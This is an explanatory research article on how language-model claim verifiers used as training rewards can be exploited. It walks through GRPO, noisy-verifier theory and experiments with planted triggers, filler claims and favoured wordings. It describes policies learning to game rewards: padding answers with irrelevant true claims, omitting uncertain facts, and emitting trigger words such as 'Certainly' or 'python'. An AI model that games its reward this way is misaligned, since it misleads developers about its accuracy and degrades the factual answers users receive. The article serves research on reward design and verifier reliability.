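# How claim verifiers built on language models and search can be exploited as training rewards

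## How does a search-augmented claim verifier produce a reward?

Large language models write fluent answers that mix true statements with false ones. One way to make them more accurate is to train them against an automatic fact-checker, called a *claim verifier*. The model answers a question, and the verifier searches for documents on each statement in the answer. A language model inside the verifier then decides whether the documents support the statement. Answers that pass receive a high *reward*, or score, and training makes similar answers more frequent.

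Verifiers make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores may learn to produce output that they wrongly score highly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. How it happens depends on how a verdict about one sentence leads to a change in the model.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the *policy*, produces outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy answers the same question several times, each answer receives a reward *r*, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average:

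advantage of answer *i* = *r*ᵢ − average(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with many samples per question because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question in its mathematics runs.

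With nothing to hold it back, the policy would move as far as the reward can push it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, explain the usual brake, a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for drifting from its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.) Training then maximises, on average,

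*r* − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting. The price depends on distance alone. A policy pays as much for moving towards accurate sentences as for moving equally far towards sentences that merely pass the check.

### One claim on its way through the verifier

Suppose someone asks a policy about the lighthouse on Hallam Skerry, an invented island. The answer correctly gives the engineer's name, the tower's height and the year the last keeper left, but it says the lighthouse began operating in 1871 when the true year is 1874.

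The verifier first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, such as "The Hallam Skerry lighthouse began operating in 1871". If the split drops a qualification or mistakes what a pronoun refers to, every later step checks a statement that isn't in the policy's answer.

The verifier next needs a search query. The one described in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sends the claim to Google unchanged. The query therefore includes the claim's wrong year, and a page containing "1871" matches it better than a page containing "1874". *VERISCORE* also reports that complex claims can make poor queries because the search fails to return relevant documents. Such claims can be hard to shorten, and the paper's example is one about the precedent set by Andrew Johnson's impeachment.

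The verifier searches a *knowledge source*, which may be the open web, Wikipedia, a set of clinical guidelines or a store of company filings. The passages it retrieves are the *evidence*. VeriScore, the verifier that Song and colleagues built, collects up to ten results and passes on the title, link and snippet of each, so the judging model sees only a few lines of each page. Human annotators found that the top result supported or contradicted its claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth 13.3%. For Hallam Skerry, the best snippet might come from a tourist site and read "work on the tower began in 1871", while a page with the true opening date ranks eleventh and never reaches the judge.

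Even a page that the search retrieves may be wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a Wikipedia article in which a table lists one debut-director award for the film *Kick* but the text mentions several.

Then the language model makes its *entailment judgment*, deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. Under VeriScore's rule, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none, and it counts as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. Everything else is inconclusive, including a claim with a part on which two results disagree. The lighthouse claim is therefore inconclusive, since starting to build a tower is not the same as operating it. But the name and year match, and a judge that misses the difference outputs "supported". When Min and colleagues tried ChatGPT as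 the judge, most of its errors were marking facts as supported when the source did not support them.

Last, the verdicts become a number. The plainest one is *factual precision*, the share of a response's claims that the verifier marks as supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a slight variant as the core of their reward:

supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)

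The added 1 avoids a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. (Their full formula can also include a bonus for the number of supported claims, and another when a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model.) They sample four answers per question. Four answers about Hallam Skerry might score as follows:

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
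| Gives 1871; the judge wrongly accepts it | 4 / 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Leaves the opening year out | 3 / 3 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Gives 1869; the judge rejects it | 3 / 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gets two of three claims wrong | 1 / 3 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

If the verifier had judged 1871 correctly, the first answer would have earned 0.60 and the answer that omits the year would have scored highest in the group. Instead, because the verifier misread one snippet, the answer with the false date was reinforced most strongly of the four.

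The formula can be exploited even when the verifier misreads nothing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this reward credits any claim supported by evidence, whether or not it is relevant to the question. If the answer with 1869 also included five *filler claims*, which are true and supported but do not address the question, such as facts about how lighthouse lenses work, its score would rise from 3/5 to 8/10. It would then score as high as the answer whose wrong date the verifier accepted, even though its own date is still wrong. Amatya and colleagues add that even at a fixed precision, the reward grows with the number of claims. A single supported claim scores 0.5, and twenty score about 0.95.

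### When the documents leave a claim open

The reward in the lighthouse example is *support-based*, meaning that it rewards only claims that the evidence supports. A *contradiction-based* reward is given unless the evidence contradicts the response. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a contradiction-based reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). Its verifier checks the whole response against the retrieved documents and returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

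The answer with 1871 gets full marks under this rule, and this time the judge has made no error. A lighthouse begun in 1871 could have opened later that year, so nothing in the snippet conflicts with the claim. The answer with 1869 gets 0 because the lighthouse could not have been operating two years before construction began.

So the two designs agree when the evidence clearly supports or contradicts a claim and differ when it is inconclusive, which is common. Annotators working for Song and colleagues labelled 320 claims from model responses against their search results. They found 55% supported, about 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% (nine claims) contradicted. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" label. These claims and search results are from 2024, and the proportions will vary with the topic and the search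 engine. If they are similar elsewhere, the choice between testing for support and testing for contradiction affects the reward for about two claims in five.

Among medical systems, *Baichuan-M3* (2026) penalises both refuted and uncertain claims, while the verifier in *G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, checks for contradictions.

### What a verdict stands for

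The training procedure receives only the verdict that a language model produced from the retrieved passages. In the lighthouse example, the verdict was "supported", even though the lighthouse did not open in 1871 and the passages do not show that it did.

A judge's verdict can match the retrieved evidence and still be false. For example, if a tourist page gives the wrong opening date, a competent judge that relies on it will read the page correctly but get the date wrong. A poor judge can also misread its evidence and still reach the correct verdict.

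Min and colleagues score whether a given source supports a fact, not whether the fact is "globally true", because they think truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider reliable. They say this requires that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports the fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the two roughly meet those conditions. Using the method in medicine or finance requires the same conditions.

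Binary RAR also has a gap, because its reward is looser than its definition of correctness. Chen, Asai and colleagues define a response as correct if evidence supports all the information in it, but they reward responses that the evidence doesn't contradict. They call the reward a proxy for true correctness, which is fair.

A *false accept* is a verdict that rewards a claim that is false or unsupported by the evidence. A *false reject* is a verdict that withholds reward from a true claim. If a claim is true but the search finds nothing about it, rewarding it is a false accept and withholding the reward is a false reject, so the judge is wrong either way. The search causes this error, so a better judge would not fix it.

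An *exploitable error* is a false accept tied to a feature of the text that the policy can learn to produce. For example, if a judge tended to accept any precise date next to a correct name, the policy could increase its reward by adding precise dates. The policy would learn little if the judge accepted a wrong date once by chance.

### From measuring instrument to live reward

The methods that now supply these rewards began as ways to compare finished models. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, prompts a model for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, breaks each biography into short facts and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automated version. For each of the three systems they tested, its best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Its judgments of individual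 facts were less reliable, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the overall percentage.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) applied the same idea beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added a measure of recall, because FActScore measures only precision and a model can score well on it by writing very little. It is hard to say in general how much the change of source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia retriever to reduce cost, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

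VeriScore, which followed the same year, checks only claims about an event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. Song and colleagues objected that both earlier methods try to check everything in a response, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. VeriScore combines precision with a recall term that compares the number of supported claims with the median number of claims in responses of the same type. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of accuracy.

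Verifier scores entered training through *preference pairs*. Tian and colleagues had the policy write several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without computing a reward during training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) likewise paired the most and least accurate of a model's own answers.

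Using the model's own answers was important for accuracy. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues used biographies from a version of the model with access to retrieved documents as the good examples. Those biographies were more accurate, but training on them lowered the model's FActScore to 23.5, compared with 41.6 when the model itself wrote both biographies in each pair. Lin and colleagues think the biographies based on retrieved documents taught the model to assert things it had not learned.

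In all this work, the verifier scored a fixed set of answers before DPO began, so if the policy changed its style during training, the verifier never scored answers in the new style. Online training removes that limit by scoring new answers from the current policy at every step, but for some years verifiers were too slow for it. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average response, using 14 model calls to extract claims, 23 Google searches and 23 more model calls to judge the results.

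Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2025, put the time to check one response at two minutes and cut it to under five seconds by running the same procedure in parallel. Their system sends all sentences to the extraction model in one batch and all claims to the judge in another, runs the searches simultaneously, and spreads the load over eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 graphics processors. This speedup makes the method practical. Their training set of roughly 4,000 questions, with four answers each, produces about 16,000 responses. Checking these one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, but only 22 hours at five seconds each. Training raised the model's average factual precision by 23.1 percentage points.

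Other groups saved time by changing what the verifier does. Rajendhran and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to extract and judge all claims in a single pass, which made the process 6.6 times faster. The model's scores have a 0.80 correlation with VeriScore's, but this measures agreement between two verifiers and is only indirect evidence that the model judges claims correctly.

Binary RAR, which also reduced hallucination in its training runs, doesn't split answers into claims, and its web search is done before training starts. Chen, Asai and colleagues stored up to ten pages for each question and dropped questions with fewer than three. During training the verifier picks passages from that store, and throughput is two to four times that of a VeriScore reward. They found the pages by searching with a reference answer to each question, so the store may lack evidence on claims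 the policy makes that the reference answer doesn't cover. They accept that some information will be missing, but expect the store to be enough to expose most incorrect answers. Because the reward is based on contradictions, an incorrect answer gets the full reward if the store lacks the evidence against it.

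## Why do a verifier's errors matter more in training than in evaluation?

Suppose a claim verifier accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. A model writes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. The verifier accepts 54 of the true claims and 8 of the 40 false ones, giving a score of 62% instead of 60%. The score is nearly correct even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error mostly cancel. Errors cancelled in much the same way when Min and colleagues scored biographies. Such errors are tolerable to someone who only wants to compare finished models.

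In training, the policy changes in response to the verdicts. If the eight false claims passed because of an exploitable error, such as a judge's tendency to accept precise dates, the policy can produce more claims like them, which would raise the false-accept rate well above 20%. So the effect of an error on training depends on what triggers it as well as how often it occurs.

### Errors that ignore the text

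Let *a* be the false-accept rate, meaning the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and *b* the false-reject rate, the share of true claims that it rejects. Assume for now that errors depend on nothing except whether the claim is true. A true claim then passes with probability 1 − *b* and a false one with probability *a*. If the true reward is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, a single formula covers both cases. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, use it as their basic model:

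expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward

Every answer receives the constant *a*, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is the true reward multiplied by *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the example above *J* is 0.7. A true claim earns 0.9 on average and a false one 0.2, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.7 but still points the right way. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, changes the size of the signal again but not its direction.)

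Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In their simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer,

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

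- If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer.
- If *J* is zero, the verifier accepts true and false answers equally often, and the policy drifts.
- If *J* is negative, the verifier favours false answers and the policy gets worse.

This theory predicts that errors only slow training down as long as *J* is positive. At *J* = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress as it would with an error-free verifier. The formula also implies that a policy that never produces the right answer (*p* = 1) never learns it, however good the verifier is.

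Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, flipping correct verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| False accepts (*a*) | False rejects (*b*) | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
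| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction each time. The two runs at *J* = 0.3 ended at different accuracies, which suggests that false accepts do more damage than false rejects at the same *J*. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

They also ran without a KL penalty, and adding one changes the prediction. With the penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A smaller *J* weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to that model. Even random errors can therefore lower the final accuracy when there is a KL penalty, and longer training won't recover it.

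### How much random error training has tolerated

Even so, experiments suggest that training tolerates random errors fairly well. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes *J* zero, the model failed to learn.

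Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show why reversing a whole group of answers leaves a usable signal. The reversal turns every advantage *A* in the group into −*A*. If it happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is

(1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*q*) × *A*

which is *J* times *A*, since here *a* and *b* both equal *q*. In their own runs on short Python problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B stayed within about one percentage point of clean training at reversal rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The drop at 40% was substantial. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, though. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

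Reversing the verdicts on single answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 with no errors. The single-answer result comes from only two runs, but it counts against Lv and colleagues' expectation that such errors would slow training and have little effect on final performance.

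Some of this tolerance seems to come from the model rather than the reward. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the policy for using 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. The policy's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, which mostly brought out that ability. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at reasoning, performed much worse with reversed rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4.

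### Errors that the policy can trigger

All of this assumed that the wording of an answer doesn't affect whether the verifier makes a mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *systematic* when it depends on the question or the text of the answer. A policy can learn to trigger such errors or to avoid them.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. The KL-penalised objective from the previous section has a known best solution, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline:

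share of an answer after training ∝ its share at the start × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the policy can phrase its answers in two equally accurate ways, an ordinary wording and a favoured one. The verifier scores every answer 0.50 in the ordinary wording and 0.95 in the favoured wording. At the start, 1% of answers use the favoured wording. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured wording against the ordinary one by exp(0.45 ÷ β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 90, so the odds rise from 1:99 to about 90:99, and the favoured wording then makes up about 48% of answers.

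| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of favoured wording | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 9% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 48% | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 8,103 | 99% | 0.94 |

The policy is exactly as truthful in the last row as in the first. The two wordings were equally accurate at the start, and the formula doesn't change the proportion of true answers within either one, because it multiplies all answers in the same wording by the same factor. But anyone watching only the reward would think the policy had improved enormously.

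An evaluation before training would barely reveal the problem, because the starting policy uses the favoured wording in only 1% of its answers, which adds just 0.0045 to its average score. Training could still reinforce the wording, since about 160 of the roughly 16,000 answers produced from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' question set would contain it even if the policy never changed. A larger β would limit the spread of the wording, but it would also limit any real gain in accuracy.

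### What happened when researchers planted a trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, but altered the checker so that it made such errors. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which solved 20.6% of the sums before training.

| What the checker did wrong | Sums solved after training |
|---|---|
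| Nothing | 85.6% |
| Rejected half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepted any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the verifier rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", the model learned to open that way and then usually did the sum correctly. But once nearly every answer opens with that word, nearly every answer gets a reward of 1. The advantages within a group are then zero, so training no longer improves the model and its accuracy levels off.

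The word "python" did far more damage because the model learned to write Python-like code and, since it couldn't run the code, make up the output. Training reinforced this habit instead of working through the sum, and the model lost the skill it had started with. OLMo3-7B, from a different model family, fell to 2.0% with the same trigger.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a trigger really were. They took the advantage that each answer would have had under a perfect checker and averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases:

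- "To the result" appeared in about 12% of initial answers, which tended to be better than average. Rewarding it led to a plateau at 68%.
- "Reason step by" was about as common, but it appeared in worse answers. The model ended up repeating its instructions and solved 2%.
- "Let me verify" also went with worse answers but was rarer, at 6%. It died out before it could take over, and accuracy reached 89%.

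A trigger also has to earn the false reward reliably. When "python" did so only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. A correct sum still earned 1 every time, so doing the arithmetic earned more than making up the output. At 80%, the trigger badly delayed training but no longer destroyed it.

The policy must also be able to produce the output that triggers the flaw. An instruction-tuned model in the same study never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) draws the same distinction for wrong answer keys. If the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key, the example is only wasted data, but if it can produce that answer, training reinforces it.

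These results show that a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how well training on it will go. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and halved the range, so that the near misses it accepted were either all slightly too high or all slightly too low. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but training on it went worse, probably because its errors now pushed the policy consistently in one direction.

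Systematic false rejects were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums, though later than usual.

### Mistakes that pass on one question or on many

A false accept can depend on the text and still do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the original tests for MBPP, a collection of Python problems. With only about three tests per problem, some wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one with these leaky tests and the other with about a hundred stricter tests per problem.

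The leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones. On new problems, scored with the stricter tests, the copy trained on the leaky tests was only 0.20 points behind, and the upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points. About half of the false accepts were wrong programs. In the other half, the fault lay with the stricter tests or with the way the test ran. The leaky tests therefore rewarded some wrong programs, but this hardly reduced the model's ability.

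The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. Programs that failed the stricter tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones early in training and 15.2% near the end, and untrained models were already writing the same kinds of wrong program. On the problem whose tests most persistently let wrong programs pass, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. A wrong program that passes also earns no more than a correct one, so when a group contains both, the reward doesn't favor the wrong one. Zhang's runs lasted 400 steps and used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the results might differ with larger models or longer training.

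Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of false accepts fixed. According to the formula with exp(reward ÷ β), this shouldn't matter, because right answers and accepted wrong answers earn equal rewards. The ratio between them should stay the same during training, with 12.8% of rewarded answers wrong.

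It mattered whether the same wrong answer passed on every question. When each wrong answer passed on only one question, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 questions, the share rose to 16.0%, an increase within the margin of error. But under GRPO as people usually run it, with eight sampled answers per question, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

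This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one question, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of false accepts from the verifier. Removing the false accept shared across questions led to a more accurate model than removing scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

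The model has about 100,000 parameters and gives two-digit answers. The protection against scattered errors failed at the highest learning rates. Li and colleagues think their account may explain why Zhang's leaky tests did so little harm, since each leak is specific to one problem, but they haven't tested this on a real language model.

Each wrong answer key also applies to only one question, and reports on the effects of wrong keys conflict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found that results in most settings stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the keys wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found more harm. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, models trained on wrong keys showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model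 trained on correct keys kept improving. Five newer training algorithms did no better than plain GRPO. But the losses Gupta and Joshi quote from this work are gradual, averaging 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong, which is far smaller than the fall from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The findings therefore conflict less than titles with phrases like "good enough" and "destructive" suggest. Random reversals weaken the signal by a factor of *J*. Mistakes confined to single questions have lowered performance by anywhere from almost nothing to several points. The plateaus and collapses came from features that reliably earned the reward and that the policy could reproduce on every question. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the literature similarly, but note that nobody has yet extended the theory of Rad and colleagues to errors that a policy can exploit.

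### From sums and programs to claims

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, so it may not carry over to claim checking. The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

A policy can exploit a claim verifier's mistakes only if they depend on something the policy can write. They probably do, since the claim's text is often the search query and is always part of what the judge reads. The closest experiment in code comes from Plesner and colleagues, who had language models predict whether programs would pass their tests and used the predictions as rewards. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. Each judge was used in one run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds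 of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate the effects of error rate and error type.

The trick must also work on many questions. A judge that accepts 1871 as the opening year of the Hallam Skerry lighthouse is wrong about one lighthouse, and that mistake resembles Zhang's leaky tests. But if the judge tends to accept any precise date beside a correct name, the weakness applies to thousands of questions. Some language-model judges have even approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

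Finally, the trick has to get more reward than honest answers do, which seems easier in claim checking than in arithmetic. A "python" trigger that worked half the time failed because a correct sum always got the full reward. Under a support-based reward, a true claim gets nothing when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. If true claims in ordinary wording pass only 55% of the time, a wording that passes 60% of the time regardless of truth gets more reward on average.

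The results showing that training can tolerate wrong rewards also depend on conditions. Random errors may do even less harm in claim checking than in mathematics, because a reward based on factual precision averages many verdicts, so some errors cancel within each answer. But the models that tolerated reversed rewards could already reason well, and a general habit of careful reasoning helps with most mathematics problems but much less with recalling an obscure date. If the policy never learned that the lighthouse opened in 1874, it will rarely produce that year for the verifier to reward. It can then raise its score by omitting the date or by wording a wrong one so that it passes.

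## When does a verifier accept a claim that its evidence does not support?

A wrong claim passes when the judging model reads more into the evidence than it contains. The table shows six ways this happens, using invented passages about the Hallam Skerry lighthouse. In each case, a strict reader would decide that the passage does not support the claim.

| What goes wrong | Passage | Claim that passes |
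|---|---|---|
| The judge checks one part and lets the rest through | "Ada Renwick designed the lighthouse." | Ada Renwick, who had trained in Edinburgh, designed the lighthouse. |
| A condition disappears | "Visitors may climb the tower if a warden is present." | Visitors may climb the tower. |
| A correlation becomes a cause | "Villages near a lighthouse lost fewer boats." | Lighthouses reduced the number of boats that villages lost. |
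| A number changes through rounding or a switch of unit | "The light is visible for 17.6 nautical miles." | The light is visible for about 18 miles. |
| Similar words have a different meaning | "The keeper's son left the island in 1931." | The keeper left the island in 1931. |
| The judge fills a gap from memory | "The lamp had a Fresnel lens." | The lamp had a type of lens invented in France. |

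People who build verifiers try to prevent these mistakes. For example, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) instructs GPT-6 Astra to reject a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, has the wrong number, date or name, is too broad, or adds an unsupported cause.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 68 cases in which a strong model had clearly misjudged whether a document supports a statement. In 47% of them, the model missed a detail of the statement. For example, one statement called the motor-racing manager Colin Kolles the "youngest son" of Romulus Kolles. GPT-4o accepted it after confirming only that he was one of the sons.

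Another 37% were misreadings of the evidence. In one case, a news story described a photographer creeping up on a lion and also called the lion "the hunter". The claim was that the camera's shutter had alerted the lion to the hunter's presence, and OpenAI's o3-mini interpreted "the hunter" as the photographer. In 9% of cases the model generalised too far, as when o3-mini took the words "motion carries" in a council transcript to mean that the vote was unanimous. The remaining 7% were numerical errors, which can also lead a verifier to reject a true claim. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct figure after counting 13 people in a group of 14.

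*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence, which biased it towards "full support", and it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

Splitting an answer into small claims should prevent some of these errors, because a detail such as "youngest son" then gets its own verdict. Splitting helps less with a condition such as "if a warden is present", which can't be checked on its own and so has to stay attached to the claim it limits. The judge can still miss it there.

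Rounding is often harmless, but in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B frequently rejected claims because they rounded a figure, so the researchers changed the model's instructions to allow minor differences. Somebody still has to decide what counts as minor. If the tolerance is too loose, the verifier will accept wrong figures, as the arithmetic checker of Egashira and colleagues did when it accepted near misses.

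A judge's reliance on memory is hard to detect because its memory is often right. The Fresnel lens was a French invention, so accepting that claim doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the passage doesn't support it. But when a judge provides the training reward, it may have learned from much of the same text as the policy. If both learned the same false belief, the judge may accept the policy's error without support from the passage. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one when both models come from the same family.

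### When careful readers disagree

Measuring a verifier's mistakes requires correct labels, but Seo and colleagues found that the labels were often wrong. They took examples from 14 public collections of documents and statements from news, medicine, law and other fields. They used a language model to remove statements that nobody could check without context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", and text matching to remove statements that only repeated the document. This left 1,749 examples, about half of them labelled as supported.

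Four models then judged every example, and for 40% of the examples at least one model disagreed with the human label. The researchers kept 344 examples in which a language model, applying three separate tests, found that the dissenting model had argued its case well. Two people examined each of these. The model was clearly wrong in only 68 of them. In 117, or 6.7% of the whole collection, the original label was wrong. The other 159, or 9.1%, were ambiguous:

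| Source of the ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document mentions "Richardson" and the statement "Terry Richardson". |
| Language | 29.6% | A company called its tweet a joke and said it meant no offence. The statement describes this as an apology. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the reader has to know that it stands for the Spanish ñ. |
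| Numbers | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds and the statement "around 198". |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set called GrayFacts, leaving a cleaner test called ClearFacts. The next table gives macro F1 scores for some of the models they tested. Macro F1 averages a model's performance on supported and unsupported statements and has a maximum of 100. The last column, calculated from their results for each kind of ambiguity, shows how many GrayFacts examples each model accepted as supported.

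| Model | Score before cleaning | Score after cleaning | Ambiguous examples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 56% |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 86% |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 84% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 87% |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, ranked second of nine before the cleaning and fifth afterwards.

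The cleaning also cut the number of unsupported examples from 869 to 693 and raised the number of supported ones from 872 to 897. Many apparent false accepts in the original collections were therefore correct verdicts or judgment calls. The true number of label errors is probably higher, since the researchers checked only examples where a model's verdict contradicted the label. They also warn that the 16% of examples they found faulty or ambiguous is not the rate in the original collections, which they had filtered and rebalanced first.

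On GrayFacts, the models scored poorly against the original labels. Even o1 scored only 9.4, below the 13.5 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect that the collections treat ambiguous cases differently. Selection must also have contributed to the low scores, because an example could enter GrayFacts only if some model had already disagreed with its label.

The acceptance rates matter more for training than the scores do. A judge that accepts 86% of ambiguous statements rewards borderline support almost as reliably as clear support, so training only weakly favors claims that the document plainly supports over claims that it might support on a generous reading.

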